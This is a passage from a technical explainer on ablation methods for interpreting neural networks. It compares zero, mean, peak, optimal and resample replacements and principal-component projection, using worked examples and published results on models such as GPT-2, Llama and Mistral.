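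Zero is a natural value for a ReLU unit because the unit outputs zero when the feature it detects is absent. It is not a natural value for a sigmoid unit, whose output is always strictly between 0 and 1. Even in ReLU networks, zero is not always much better than the mean, because the result depends on what the next layers do. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) followed up the earlier study with simpler ReLU and sigmoid networks. They used zeros by default and report that means did slightly less harm in a few cases.

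### Peak ablation

If a unit has a resting value, one could replace its activation with that value, whether or not it is zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose this in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* and call it peak ablation. They record a unit's activations, sort them into narrow bins, and replace the activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin.

The mean is the best single guess at a number if we penalise the square of the error, while the peak, the most common value, is the best guess if every error counts the same, however large. The ear detector's peak is 0, which works well as the constant if the next layers only use whether the unit is on, but slightly worse than the mean if they use its exact value.

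Pochinkov and colleagues applied the idea to attention heads, whose outputs don't pass through a function like ReLU. Their units are the entries of the short vector that a head produces before its final matrix. Most of these vary more or less symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are nearly the same number. A minority have their peak elsewhere, or have two peaks. The experiment ablated randomly chosen units, a tenth at a time, and repeated this with three random selections. With half the units gone, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly this often:

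| Replacement | Accuracy (60.05% when intact) |
|---|---|
| Peak | 51.30% |
| Mean | 49.71% |
| Zero | 48.03% |
| Activations from random or generated text | 17.93% to 27.01% |

The three constants ranked in the same order in OPT, another language model, when scored by loss. In an image model, the choice among them made no significant difference. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, the peak did slightly better than the mean and zero when half the units were ablated. With nine tenths ablated, it did much worse, scoring 6.4 percent against 10.5 for the mean and 11.2 for zero.

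So the advantage is real in some models but small, as one would expect if the three values coincide for most units. Choosing each unit's peak separately also ignores how the units vary together. If two units are never at their peaks at the same time, setting both to their peaks creates a combination that the network never produces.

### Optimal ablation

The mean and the peak are both guesses at a harmless constant. Li and Janson search for one directly. For a component and a set of inputs, let g(a) be the average loss of the ablated model when the constant a replaces the activation, with the intact model's predictions as the target. The optimal constant a* is the one that makes g(a) smallest:

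g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every constant a

By definition, a* gives an average loss at least as low as any other constant. Li and Janson prove that it also does at least as well as any random replacement that is independent of the current input. Suppose we draw a random value A for each input. Because the draw is independent of the input, the average loss over the inputs for which A equals a particular value a is g(a). The overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over all the draws, which can't be lower than g(a*), the minimum of g. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use replacements that are independent of the current input, so none of them can have a smaller gap than a*.

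The proof relies on independence when it equates the average loss among those inputs with g(a). If the replacement depends on the input, the inputs that receive a particular value aren't a random selection, and the result can fail. In the extreme case, we replace each activation with itself and the gap is zero. Wang and colleagues' template means depend less on the input, but they still differ between templates, so they can beat the best single constant without contradicting the theorem. Li and Janson call a replacement "total" if it is independent of the input and "partial" otherwise.

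In the ear detector example, when the next layers compute f(x), searching for the best constant gives 0.1. The damage is then 0.09, slightly less than with zero and a tenth as much as with the mean. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, Li and Janson found that, for the median component, the gap with the optimal constant was about a third of the gap with the mean.

#### When the mean is already optimal

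The mean minimised the damage in the three-number example because the rest of the model was linear. Under Li and Janson's more general condition, the weights that the later layers apply to the activation can vary between inputs, but they must be independent of the activation, and the loss must be the squared change in the output.

Independence can fail even when the output is a linear function of the activation for any given input. Suppose an activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and later layers multiply it by 1 when it is 0 and by 3 when it is 2. This could happen if another part of the network detects the same feature and increases the weight. Replacing the activation with its mean, 1, does damage of (1² × 1² + 3² × 1²)/2 = 5. Replacing it with 1.8 does damage of (1² × 1.8² + 3² × 0.2²)/2 = 1.8. The best constant is closer to the value that gets the larger weight, because errors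 there do more damage.

Attention heads in a transformer weight each token using the same stream that contains the activation, so the condition is unlikely to hold exactly, even for a component whose output passes through few later layers. It is more plausible as an approximation for small changes to the stream. The mean is then a sensible first choice, and Li and Janson start their search from it.

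#### Finding the constant

No formula gives the optimal constant for a real network, so Li and Janson search for it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. Starting from the mean, they run the ablated model on a small batch of inputs, compute which change to the constant would lower the loss, take a small step in that direction and repeat. For an attention head, they optimise the short vector before the final matrix, because otherwise the constant could include directions that the head can't write to. They leave the activation at the first token unchanged, because in their setup that token is the same padding token in every text and the component's activation there carries no information.

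Finding the optimal constant takes a modest amount of computation for a single component, but the amount rises quickly when a researcher compares many sets of components. Although a component's mean is the same whatever else the researcher ablates, its optimal constant depends on what the other components contribute. A method that removes components one after another, like the pruning procedure of García-Carrasco and colleagues, would need a new search at every step. Li and Janson consider this intractable, and instead adjust the constants and the choice of components at the same time.

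#### Mechanisms the model did not use

A constant that gives a low loss may still change how the model performs the task. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, especially if the model can reach the same answer in several ways. They think this is unlikely to matter much for complex tasks, because having many unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

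GPT-2 small gives a reason to doubt that argument. Its backup heads copy the right name only when the main heads are missing, so there is at least one idle mechanism in the model and task that Li and Janson use for their main comparison. Suppose a backup head starts copying only when the main head's output is close to some value that it never normally takes. The search can find that value, and then the main head will seem unimportant even though it does all the copying in the intact model.

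Whether this is a mistake depends on what "importance" means. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component. If a backup can do the component's job, the model could have performed just as well. But the same experiment gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to describe what the intact model does.

The danger is greater when the search adjusts many constants together. Keeping a small circuit in GPT-2 small and replacing everything else can involve a constant for each of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, or about 18,000 adjustable numbers. Because these numbers are the same for every input, they can't contain the name that the model has to produce. But they can contain anything that all the task's prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name, and the search is likely to put it there because doing so lowers the loss. Testing the constants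 on fresh prompts guards against overfitting to particular examples, but not against this. A better check would be to repeat the search on an absurd task, like the one in the pruning replication. If the search succeeds there too, a low loss on the real task is little evidence of how the intact model does it.

### The case for resample ablation

Any of the constants discussed so far may be a value that the component never outputs. Suppose a component represents the day of the week as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day. During training, the later layers only received points on the circle, so we don't know what they will do with the centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's output on another input, which does represent a day.

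Resampling is central to causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing explanations of what a network does. Pochinkov and colleagues' resampling test is a looser version of it. If an explanation implies that certain differences between inputs shouldn't matter to a component, the researcher replaces the component's activation with its activation from another input that differs only in those ways. If the explanation is right, the model should still perform well. A mean would be less suitable for this test because it could be an unnatural value that harms performance even if the explanation were correct.

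Mean ablation can also improve a model's performance. Suppose a component adds random noise that makes the predictions slightly worse. Replacing its activation with the mean removes the noise, so the model performs better if we score it against the correct answers. That improvement could hide some of the damage from ablating other components at the same time. Resampling avoids this problem because a resampled activation is just as noisy as the original.

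The ear detector example supports resampling. When the next layers compute f(x), a random draw does 0.18 damage, compared with 0.9 for the mean. The draw is usually 0, which is usually the correct value, and it is never the misleading intermediate value.

### The reply: a resampled value spoofs

Li and Janson reply that a real value from the wrong input is still false information, which made the loss infinite in their two-input classifier.

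We can measure the effect in a linear model. If x′ is an independent draw from the same activations, the output changes by w·x′ − w·x, and

mean squared change = variance of w·x′ + variance of w·x = 2 × variance of w·x

In the three-number example, the random draw matches the true x3 half the time and changes the output by 4 the other half, so the damage is 4²/2 = 8. Losing the information accounts for 4, as it does with the mean, and the randomness of the replacement value adds the other 4. In a linear model, resampling doubles every component's damage compared with the mean, so it would still rank the components in the same order. In a nonlinear model, the extra damage can vary greatly between components.

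A realistic value for one component can still leave the whole state unrealistic, as the example of a French activation in an English sentence showed. Li and Janson point out that the parts of a network are usually so closely related that a neuron's neighbours almost determine its value, so nearly any replacement creates an unfamiliar combination. Taking the replacement from an input as similar as possible to the current one reduces the conflict, but the replacement then depends on the current input and may carry useful information about it.

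In the tests by Pochinkov and colleagues, resampling usually did the most damage by a wide margin. This is weaker evidence against resampling than it appears, because they took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, and for the image model from random pixels. The main argument for resampling is that the replacements resemble the activations the model produces on the evaluation inputs, and activations from these sources needn't. In RoBERTa, with nine tenths of the units ablated, activations from random tokens even gave the lowest loss of any replacement.

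The extra harm makes resampling a demanding test of the claim that a component does not matter. If the model still predicts well when it receives false values from a component, then little of the later computation depends on that component's variation, at least on these inputs. A small gap under an optimised constant is weaker evidence, because the search may have found an especially convenient value. However, the optimised constant gives stronger evidence that the model needs a component's information. A large gap that remains after a thorough search for the best constant is unlikely to come from a bad choice of replacement, whereas a large gap under resampling may be mostly spoofing.

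## Projecting activations onto their top principal components

Replacing an activation with a constant or a random draw, as discussed so far, discards everything it carries about the current input. A head's output might vary along a dozen directions that affect later layers and fifty that don't, and overwriting the whole activation replaces both. For a researcher who may want to discard less, principal components provide a set of directions to choose from.

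### Finding the directions

The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model on the reference inputs and record N activations of the component. Stack them into a table with one activation per row. If an activation has d entries, the table has N rows and d columns.
2. Average the rows to get the mean μ, and subtract μ from every row.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the centred table, which is a standard way of factoring a table of numbers. It gives directions u₁, u₂, … u_d, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest, and a singular value sᵢ for each direction, largest first.

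The variance along the i-th direction is λᵢ = sᵢ² ÷ N. Dividing λᵢ by the sum of all the λ's gives that direction's share of the total variance, as *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) sets out.

With many activations, it is easier to build up the d × d covariance matrix and take its eigenvectors, which are the same directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the residual streams of ten language models. They averaged five million activations to get each mean and computed the directions from the first 50,000. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) also uses a matrix of this kind, but treats variances below 10⁻¹⁵ as zero and rescales every remaining direction to a variance of 1. The rescaling suits that paper's goal of finding better coordinates for describing a network, but a researcher who rescales for an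 ablation must undo it before writing the activation back.

PCA always produces components at right angles to each other, so those angles needn't reflect anything in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a network's features can be correlated or partly overlap. A single principal component may therefore mix several features.

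### Keeping the top directions or removing them

The number uᵢ·(x − μ) is an activation's distance from the centre along direction uᵢ. Adding up all d of these pieces and the mean gives back the activation exactly. The two ablations each leave some pieces out:

top-k projection: μ + (u₁·(x − μ)) u₁ + … + (uₖ·(x − μ)) uₖ

top-k removal: x − (u₁·(x − μ)) u₁ − … − (uₖ·(x − μ)) uₖ

When k = 0, the projection keeps no components and replaces the activation with the mean μ, which is mean ablation. When k = d, it keeps all of them and leaves the activation unchanged. A researcher can therefore start from mean ablation and restore one direction at a time by increasing k. Removing k components instead leaves the activation unchanged at k = 0 and becomes mean ablation at k = d.

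In the three-number example, x2 has a variance of 9, x3 has a variance of 1 and x1 doesn't vary. The first principal component is therefore the direction of x2, the second the direction of x3, and the third the direction of x1. The model still computes y = x1 + 2·x3.

| k | Projection writes | Damage | Removal writes | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0, 0) | 4 | (10, x2, x3) | 0 |
| 1 | (10, x2, 0) | 4 | (10, 0, x3) | 0 |
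| 2 | (10, x2, x3) | 0 | (10, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (10, x2, x3) | 0 | (10, 0, 0) | 4 |

In every row, the damage from projection and the damage from removal add up to 4, the damage from mean ablation. This always happens when the output is a weighted sum w·x, because the values along different principal components are uncorrelated. Each discarded direction then adds (w·uᵢ)² × λᵢ to the damage, whatever else the researcher discards. In a real network, the two damages don't have to add up this way. Later layers might need both parts of the activation, in which case projection and removal could each do the full damage, or either part might be enough, in which case neither would do much. We therefore can't infer the result of one from the result of the other.

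Researchers use the name "principal-component ablation" for both operations, although they test opposite claims. Top-k projection tests whether the top k directions are enough for the model to work, while top-k removal tests whether the model needs them. Suppose someone removes the first direction in our example and reports that principal-component ablation with k = 1 did no damage. The result shows that the model does not use that direction, but a reader who thought the report meant projection would conclude that the direction holds all the information the model uses.

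*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) projected activations in three image classifiers onto enough top principal components to cover 95 percent of the variance, which was 14 to 16 directions out of 512. Accuracy went from 86.84 to 86.80 percent in the first classifier, 85.90 to 85.84 in the second and 88.37 to 88.39 in the third. This is good evidence that about 15 directions are enough for choosing the label. The paper also calls the discarded directions noise, which doesn't follow from these results. Accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, so it can miss changes in the classifier's confidence, and a direction that doesn't help to name the object may still carry information about the picture.

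*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removes principal directions from the outputs of a group of attention heads that write a token's position into the residual stream. It fits the part of the outputs that depends on position and projects out that part's top 20 principal directions, which hold 88 percent of its variance. This raised the next-token loss by 0.0117. The increase was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028, and the loss on punctuation hardly changed. Removing 20 random directions instead raised the loss by 0.0011, and removing the original 20 from other heads in the same layer raised it by 0.0003.

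These controls are less demanding than they look. The other heads were chosen because they don't write into those directions, so there was little to remove. Twenty random directions also probably hold much less of the heads' variance than the top 20 directions fitted to their output. A harder control would remove an equal amount of variance from the same heads along directions unrelated to position. If the projection also removed the heads' average output, some of the 0.0117 may come from losing that constant.

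### Testing whether a subspace holds all the relevant information

Projection is a partial ablation in Li and Janson's sense, because the part it keeps still depends on the current input. It can therefore do less damage than the best constant. In the three-number example, the damage is 4 with the best constant and 0 with top-2 projection. A small gap after projection suggests only that the model can do without the variation along the discarded directions, and the component may still be important.

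The projected activations may still carry some information about the discarded variation. The values along two principal components are uncorrelated, but one can still determine the other. For example, if a network component represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, projecting them onto one direction puts them on a line. The position on the line still identifies the day unless two days land on the same spot, although later layers may be unable to extract the day from that position.

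Li and Janson describe a more general test of this kind. The hypothesis is that all the relevant information in an activation lies in some subspace W, meaning a chosen set of directions and all their combinations. To test it, the researcher keeps the part of the activation that lies in W and sets the rest to a constant. If P stands for the operation that keeps only the part in W, we can rearrange the formula for top-k projection to show that it is a case of this test:

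μ + P(x − μ) = Px + (μ − Pμ)

The first term, Px, is the part of the activation in W, and the second is the part of the mean outside W, which is the same for every input. Top-k projection is the subspace test with W spanned by the top k principal components and the mean as the constant. Li and Janson would replace the mean outside W with the optimal constant, so a hypothesis that fails with the mean may still pass. They add that this test needs no new theory, since we can treat the parts of the activation inside and outside W as two components and ablate only the part outside.

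W can also be chosen from a theory of what the component does, rather than from variance. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a single attention head and proposes that it lowers the score of words that appear earlier in the text and that the model is about to predict again. For each earlier word, the relevant direction is the one the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for that word. The test keeps only the head's output along this direction, and only where it lowers the score. It also mean-ablates what the head copies from every earlier word that the model isn't strongly predicting. The remaining performance is then due to the proposed mechanism, apart from what the averages supply. A top-k projection chooses directions without such a theory, so when it succeeds, the researcher still has to find out what the directions represent.

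Li and Janson also propose a looser hypothesis, that each activation has some adequate replacement in W. To test it, the researcher searches W for the best replacement for each input separately. Because this search takes a lot of compute, they suggest training a function that maps inputs to values in W and checking it against a full search on a few inputs.

The second hypothesis can be true when the first is false, because the first test measures where the intact model stores its information and the second measures what the later layers could use. Let W be the direction of x1 in the three-number example. The component always outputs 10 there, so its activity in W carries no information, and the first test gives damage of 4. In the second test, we may write (12, 0, 0) when the intact output is 12 and (8, 0, 0) when it is 8, which does no damage. The later layers can read the answer from x1,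 but the component never writes it there.

### Mistakes in centring

Leaving out the mean at either stage, when finding the directions or when writing the result, can change the outcome drastically.

If we skip the subtraction in step 2, the calculation ranks directions by their average squared distance from zero instead of from the centre. For any direction:

average squared distance from zero = variance + (mean along that direction)²

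This gives 0 + 100 for x1, 9 + 0 for x2 and 1 + 0 for x3. The top direction is now x1, which never varies. Removing it changes each activation to (0, x2, x3), which lowers every output by 10 and causes damage of 100. With centring, the top direction is x2, and removing it causes no damage.

| Procedure | Value written | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove top direction, found without centring | (0, x2, x3) | 100 |
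| Remove top direction, found with centring | (10, 0, x3) | 0 |
| Project onto top centred direction, mean added back | (10, x2, 0) | 4 |
| Project onto top centred direction, mean forgotten | (0, x2, 0) | 104 |

The last row shows the other mistake, which is leaving the mean out of the result. The directions are right, but without the mean the model outputs 0 every time, so the damage is 104, the same as with zero ablation, even though the edit keeps the direction with 90 percent of the variance.

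A constant comes first only if it is large enough. If x1 were always 2, its squared distance would be 4, and x2 would come first even without centring. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls it a folk theorem that the first uncentred direction nearly matches the direction of a large mean. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports such a match in its own data and explains that if the match is exact, the second uncentred direction is the first centred one, the third uncentred direction is the second centred one, and so on.

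This shift by one place need not change the result of projection if one extra direction is kept. In the example, projecting onto the top two uncentred directions gives (10, x2, 0), the same result as the centred top-1 projection, because the extra direction restores the constant. But removing the top two uncentred directions takes out both the constant and x2 and causes damage of 100, which might mislead a researcher into concluding that the model depends heavily on the directions in which the activation varies most.

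In the opposite case, the activations vary most along the direction of the mean. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* proves that the centred and uncentred calculations then agree on the first direction. Centring still matters when removing the component along that direction. The correct removal subtracts (u₁·(x − μ)) u₁, which leaves the mean along u₁ in place. Subtracting (u₁·x) u₁ instead removes the whole mean if u₁ is parallel to it. Some language models are close to this case. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between the first centred direction and the mean, where 1 would mean exactly parallel.

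### Outlier tokens

The first principal component can line up with the mean because some models have massive activations at a few tokens. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have a value of 0. The mean along that direction is 10, and the variance is 9,900. If the other 767 directions each have a variance of 1, the outlier direction accounts for 93 percent of the total variance.

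Top-1 projection would keep 93 percent of the variance here but delete almost all information about the text. It preserves the difference between the outlier and the other 99 tokens, but sets each of those 99 very close to the mean. Top-1 removal fails differently, because it sets every token to 10 along the outlier direction. This shrinks the outlier by 99 percent and moves every ordinary token ten units from its usual value.

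Delisle and Tan studied middle layers of real models, where the first component held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. To measure the damage from ablation, they set the residual stream's value along that component to its mean, using either one mean for all tokens or a separate mean for each position. The first two columns below give the first component's share of the variance with and without the first token of each text. The other columns give the ablation gap, measured against the actual next token.

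| Model | Share, all tokens | Share, first token left out | Gap, one mean | Gap, mean per position | Gap, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.799 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.010 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.545 | 0.143 | 0.013 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.865 | 1.859 | 0.007 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the first principal component mostly separates the first token from the others. Replacing every token's value along this component with a single mean therefore gives the first token a badly wrong value. Using a separate mean for each position gives the first token nearly the right value, and the damage from ablation almost disappears. With only the single mean, a researcher would have concluded that these models rely heavily on how their activations vary along this component, when most of that variation is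 a fixed difference between the first token and the rest.

In Pythia and Qwen, dropping the first token hardly changes the first component's share, so outliers must also occur later in the text. Their positions vary between texts, so position means can't fully restore them.

The first component's share of the variance also depends on whether the text begins with the special start marker that Llama's software normally adds. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token, the first component held 3 percent of the variance with the marker but still held 91 percent without it.

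Filtering by size is more reliable because it doesn't depend on knowing where the outliers are. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan left out every activation more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8 percent of the activations and lowered the first component's share from 99.7 to 2.9 percent. But the cutoff needs checking at each layer. In a late layer of the same model, a cutoff of ten times the median lowered the share from 75 to 8 percent, while a cutoff of twenty times removed nothing.

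A researcher who excludes outlier tokens when fitting the directions should also leave those tokens unablated. The top k directions from ordinary tokens are unlikely to include the outlier direction, so projecting an outlier onto them would remove most of its magnitude. Losing that massive activation would then cause the damage, regardless of what the ordinary directions contribute.

### How many activations to use, and which ones to test on

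Like a mean, a projection looks better than it is when tested on the same activations used to compute it. Suppose we had recorded only two activations in the three-number example, (10, 3, 1) and (10, −3, −1). Their mean, (10, 0, 0), is correct. But x2 and x3 happen to rise and fall together in this sample, so the first direction is a mixture of the two, proportional to (0, 3, 1).

Projecting the two recorded activations onto this direction reproduces them exactly and does no damage. But the projection turns (10, 3, −1), which we didn't record, into (10, 2.4, 0.8). The model then outputs 11.6 instead of 8, a squared change of about 13. The fourth activation, (10, −3, 1), gives the same error. With the true first direction, the damage would have been 4 on every activation.

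When a sample has fewer activations than each activation has dimensions, projecting onto the top principal components can reproduce the sample perfectly without keeping every dimension. This is because N activations vary along at most N − 1 directions after we subtract their mean. For example, if we record 100 activations of 768 numbers each, projecting onto the top 99 directions reproduces all 100 exactly, even if activations on other text vary in all 768 directions.

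*Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs with fast training and conformal uncertainty* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations with neural networks, gives a bound on how fast the problem shrinks. It concerns the average squared distance between an activation and its projection, on fresh data:

expected distance with estimated directions ≤ distance with the best k directions + √(Q·k/N) + C/N

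Q and C are constants that depend on the data. The middle term is the error from estimating the directions, and the last is the error from estimating the mean. With four times as many activations, the middle term halves and the last falls to a quarter. The number of activations needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to the number of directions kept. Q and C are usually unknown, so the bound doesn't give the number of activations needed in practice. It also limits the distance rather than the ablation gap, so a small error in a direction that strongly affects later layers can still produce a large gap.

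Individual principal components can also be unstable when their variances are close. If activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, with equal variance in every direction of its plane, then the direction that comes first depends only on which reference inputs were sampled. A top-1 projection would change with each new set of reference inputs, but a top-2 projection would always keep the whole plane.

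The simplest protection is to find the mean and directions on one set of texts and measure the gap on another. Delisle and Tan did this by evaluating on texts from articles outside the training sample. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used the same activations to find the directions and report its results. It projected a layer's activations onto between 1 and 50 components, added the mean back, and compared the result with human judgements of which objects are alike. It notes that finding principal components uses no labels. The directions therefore can't be tuned to the human judgements, but they can still fit accidents of the image set, as the two-activation example shows. This matters little when describing those images, but more when making claims about new ones.

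The choice of reference inputs affects projection as much as it affects the mean. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) compressed activations inside image classifiers to see whether the networks had memorised their training data. They trained some networks on partly random labels, which forces memorisation, and plotted accuracy against the number of directions kept. With principal components, even the memorising networks regained good accuracy with only a few directions kept, so the method distinguished the networks poorly. A factorisation that allows no negative numbers distinguished them better.

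Collins and colleagues attribute this to principal components being an efficient form of compression. Their choice of inputs probably helped too. They fitted each compression to a batch of images from a single class and tested it on the same batch. The activations in such a batch share features that already indicate the right label, so a compression can score well without keeping anything that distinguishes one image from another. When they mixed the classes, they needed more directions to compress the activations. The number of directions a layer needs therefore depends on the inputs used to compute the directions and the mean, and researchers should report which inputs they used for each.

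## Whether high-variance directions are the ones the model uses

Top-k projection keeps the directions in which an activation varies most, but these may not be the directions the model uses. In the three-number example, the first principal component, x2, accounts for 90 percent of the variance, yet keeping it does no better than mean ablation.

Losing a direction there costs its variance times the square of its weight in y = x1 + 2·x3:

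| Direction | Variance | Squared weight | Damage if lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A direction matters only if it both varies and affects the output, which here is true only of x3.

### Variance times sensitivity

A similar rule holds approximately for nonlinear networks if the ablation changes the activation only slightly. Let L(x) be the loss on one input when the component outputs x, and suppose the ablation adds δ to x. Then

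L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each direction, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀHu is the curvature along u, which we can call the model's sensitivity to u.

Top-k projection discards the deviation along every direction after the k-th. If cᵢ = uᵢ·(x − μ) is the deviation along uᵢ, then δ is minus the sum of cᵢuᵢ over all i > k. The average gap follows in three steps:

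1. Measure the loss as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. It is 0 without an edit and can't be lower, so the slope g is 0 and the middle term vanishes.
2. Put δ into the last term. Each pair of discarded directions contributes ½ cᵢcⱼ uᵢᵀHuⱼ.
3. Average over the inputs, assuming that H is the same for all of them. The average of cᵢcⱼ is 0 for two different principal components, because they are uncorrelated, and λᵢ when i = j.

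This leaves

ablation gap ≈ ½ Σ λᵢ uᵢᵀHuᵢ, summed over i > k

In the three-number example, the damage is (w·δ)², so H = 2wwᵀ. The sensitivity to x3 is 2 × 2² = 8, and removing x3 causes damage of ½ × 1 × 8 = 4, as in the table.

Keeping the top principal components minimises the sum of the discarded variances λᵢ, which doesn't account for how sensitive the model is to each direction. Ranking directions by variance therefore gives the right order if the model is about equally sensitive to all of them, but not if sensitivity rises faster than variance falls. For example, a direction with 1 percent of the variance matters more than one with 50 percent if the model is over 50 times as sensitive to it.

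The approximation can be very inaccurate for large edits. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and an ablation shifts the difference between their raw scores by d. The formula gives a loss of d²/8. For d = 1 that is 0.125, close to the exact 0.120, but for d = 10 it is 12.5, while the exact loss is 4.3. The formula can also underestimate the loss. If the model starts by giving one token a probability of 0.993, and a shift of 10 gives the other token that probability instead, the formula gives 0.33, while the exact loss is 4.9.

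The other assumptions can fail too. With the actual next token as the target, g is usually not 0, and the middle term can make the gap negative. The curvature can also depend on the activation, as in the earlier example where later layers multiplied an activation by 1 or by 3, and then the cross terms between directions may not average out. If we project at every token of a text, changes at different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another. The formula helps explain why a direction's variance can be a poor guide to its importance, but finding the gap still requires running the ablated model.

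### Two features, equally well learned

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks that had to use two features equally. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to equal a single digit in the list, and another had to indicate whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which is much harder to learn. The two features are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. After training, the networks got both right on new inputs.

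The easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one did. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network's activations, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one.

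The network is more sensitive to the hard feature, which compensates for that feature's low variance. Lampinen and colleagues also pushed activations along each feature's direction, and a smaller push was enough to flip the answer for the hard feature. Suppose the easy feature moves the activation by ±3 and the hard one by ±1. For each to move its own output score by ±6, the weights must be 2 and 6. Variance times squared weight is then 36 for both features (9 × 4 for the easy one and 1 × 36 for the hard one).

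A researcher probably couldn't correct for this in any simple way by learning which features get too much variance. Teaching the network the hard feature first reduced the difference in variance without eliminating it, and features present in a tenth of the training inputs got less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. But in one experiment on images, networks with residual connections represented shape with more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

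Lampinen and colleagues think their result may explain an earlier one. Friedman and colleagues had simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of its keys and queries, the vectors an attention head compares to select which tokens to read. The simplified model behaved correctly on ordinary test data but not on more difficult tests. If the difficult cases depend on low-variance features, a projection onto the top components can remove those features and still leave the model working on typical inputs.

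### Low-variance directions in language models

In large language models, removing the directions with the least variance often does little harm. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make models smaller. It rotates the residual stream so that its coordinates line up with principal components, then deletes the lowest-variance coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Each attention and MLP block gets its own rotation because the principal components differ between blocks.

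Their calculation doesn't subtract the mean, but this matters less here than it did for removing top directions. A direction ranks last without centring only if its variance plus its squared mean is small, so setting it to zero loses little of either. They also compute the directions after the model has rescaled every token's stream to the same length, so a few tokens with massive activations can't dominate the calculation just because their vectors are long.

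The table shows the ablation gap on Wikipedia text when a given share of the directions is missing throughout the model. The gaps are calculated from the perplexities in *SliceGPT*.

| Model | 10% removed | 25% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| OPT-66B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

With a quarter of the directions removed and before any retraining, OPT-66B kept 99 percent of its average score on five sets of questions and LLaMA-2-70B kept 96 percent. Phi-2, a much smaller model, kept 87 percent.

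This is decent evidence that these models aren't extremely sensitive to their lowest-variance directions. The choice of directions clearly matters, since Ashkboos and colleagues first deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norm, without rotating, and the perplexity rose into the thousands after they had deleted only a few. But the results provide little evidence about the order of the remaining directions. A loss increase of 0.28 is also large if the goal is to explain a model, even if it is acceptable when the goal is to run it with less compute.

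Different parts of a transformer need very different numbers of directions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) recorded ten million activations, each with 4,096 numbers, at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They looked at the summed output of the layer's attention heads, the MLP output, and the residual stream.

They first measured how evenly the variation is spread. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ, and then

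effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank is d if all d directions vary equally and 1 if only one varies. In the three-number example, the singular values are in the ratio 3:1:0, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. The effective rank was about 60 percent of the number of dimensions for the attention output, and about 90 percent for the MLP output and the residual stream.

They then restored the directions in order of variance and measured the model's loss:

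| Activation | Effective rank | Directions needed to recover over 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 39.1% |
| MLP output | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

Attention outputs needed fewer directions than the other two, as the variance suggested, but the variance was a poor guide to how many each needed. Attention outputs needed fewer than their effective rank might suggest, and the other two needed more.

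The 96.9 percent for the residual stream seems to conflict with *SliceGPT*, which removes a quarter of the stream's directions. Much of the difference may come from different standards for acceptable damage. If zeroing the stream raised the loss by 10, recovering 99 percent of that increase would still leave the loss 0.1 higher, which is about the increase from removing a tenth of the directions in the LLaMA-2 models.

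Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the attention output's low dimension largely to the matrix that maps the heads' short vectors into the residual stream, which shrinks some directions much more than others. The heads also write to overlapping directions, so together they cover fewer dimensions than the sum of their individual dimensions.

### Random directions as a control

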